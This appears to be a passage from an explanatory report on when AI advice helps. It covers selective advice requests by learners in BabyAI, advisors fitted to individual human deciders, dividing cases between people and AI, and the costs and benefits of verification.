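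The researchers tested it on two tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple games with written instructions, with small language models as advisors. These are the results for the first task, averaged over 20 runs:

| When the learner asked for advice | Average return | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When the estimated gain exceeded the price | 0.122 | 75 |

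Constant advice was worse than none because wrong recommendations kept overriding a learner that was improving on its own. Increasing the advisor's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made almost no difference, with the selective learner's return at 0.123. The money saved by asking for advice less often was therefore worth more than any benefit from the larger advisor.

Choosing carefully when to ask for advice may not have been necessary. A learner that made the same number of requests at the start of training did about as well, and on the second task selective advice gave no benefit. When the first task ran for 500 attempts instead of 60, the advantage shrank enough that it could have been due to chance. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by requesting a little advice early.

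The learner also screened advice against its own estimates. When the researchers corrupted some of the advice, the screen accepted about 65% of the correct advice and 47% of the corrupted advice, a J of only 0.18. With half of the advice corrupted, switching the screen off slightly improved returns because it had rejected so much correct advice.

For human deciders, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose an advisor fitted to one person's strengths and habits. The person decides first, and the advisor speaks up only if it expects to help. For each case it minimises

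expected loss = A × (loss if the advice is followed) + (1 − A) × (loss if the person's first answer stands) + cost of considering a contradiction

where A is the person's estimated chance of accepting the advice. The last term applies only when the advisor contradicts the person.

Suppose a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is a loss of 1 unit. An advisor that is right with probability q should contradict the person only if A × (2q − 1) exceeds the loss from considering the contradiction, where A is the probability that she accepts the advice. Suppose q is 80% and that loss is 0.1. If she would accept the advice 40% of the time, the expected gain from contradicting her is 0.24, so the advisor should speak up. If she would accept it 10% of the time, the expected gain is only 0.06, so the advisor should stay silent. The best advisor for her may therefore be less accurate overall than another,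 as long as it is more accurate on the cases where she errs and is willing to change her mind.

In simulations with real data, advisors fitted to the person they advise added more value than advisors trained only for accuracy, which sometimes left the person worse off than no advice. The simulations used modelled reactions to advice, so the gain with real users is unknown. Fitting an advisor requires a record of each person's decisions, confidence and responses to earlier advice.

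### Dividing cases between people and AI

A cheaper option is to keep the same advisor and people but change which cases each decides. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could use outside sources and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

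When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research added something. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. From the relation between the AI's estimate and people's accuracy, the researchers predicted how well different arrangements would do:

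| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| People, with the estimate reduced to three levels | 73.2% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's full estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without the estimate | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with the estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested the five arrangements that involve people. All the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions and supported the main comparisons.

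Showing people the AI's estimate raised accuracy by 6.2 points when they decided every case, but by only 0.3 points when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Most of the benefit of the advice came from cases that didn't need a person. When the AI decides those cases and people decide the rest without seeing its estimate, they judge the case rather than the advice, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. This arrangement improves accuracy and also lowers labour costs, because people spend no time on the automated cases.

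The best division of cases between people and AI depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still decide some uncertain cases, but that even the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For this task, paying people to decide cases would therefore add almost no accuracy.

### Should the verifier come first?

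The argument for spending on the verifier first is strongest when a system learns. A verifier's mistake on one case can mislead the system on thousands of later ones, and a bad verifier can hide whether spending on the advisor helped. The argument is also strong when new discoveries are scarce, as in NOVA, but it can fail in other settings.

In one-off decisions, where nobody learns from the result, a verifier's mistake does no damage beyond the decision itself, and the same proportional cut to either factor in the gate formula has the same effect. Cuts of one percentage point can differ, however. If an advisor is wrong 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 40% of the wrong proposals, a point off the advisor's error rate prevents four wrong approvals per 1,000 decisions, while a point off the verifier's prevents one. If both improvements cost the same, the advisor should come first. A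 fixed investment in either role, such as a large set of tests, is also hard to recover from a handful of decisions.

If a verifier's errors are random and only slow learning, a better verifier is worth no more than the training time it saves. If training time is roughly proportional to 1/J, a run that costs $10,000 with a perfect verifier costs about $12,500 with a J of 0.8, so a perfect verifier would be worth at most about $2,500 more. The developer must first establish that the errors are random, because an exploitable error could waste the whole run.

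When an AI's recommendation takes effect automatically and nobody can override it, every wrong proposal gets through, so each percentage-point reduction in the advisor's error rate prevents ten wrong decisions per 1,000. A later check can help people retrain or replace the advisor, but it can't correct the current decision. Restoring the power to override may be more useful than improving either the advisor or the verifier. The reverse problem occurs when people can ignore the verifier. Before managers coached them, clinicians at Penda Health left serious problems uncorrected despite valid alerts, so a more accurate verifier would probably have helped little at that stage.

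Checking can take as much effort as doing the task. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes researching each AI answer and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ro and colleagues found that a single AI check could raise the cost of a task up to 53-fold, and that more expensive checks were not always more accurate.

Even a perfect check can cost more than it saves. Suppose the AI is free and right 70% of the time, and a person can do the task for $40. Checking the AI's answer and having the person redo the 30% that are wrong costs the price of the check plus $12 on average, so it saves money only if the check costs less than $28. If the check costs $40, the total is $52, which is $12 more than having the person do the task alone. If the person is right 95% of the time, the check raises accuracy to 98.5%, because an error requires both the AI and the person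 to fail. That gain is worth the extra $12 only if an error costs more than about $340.
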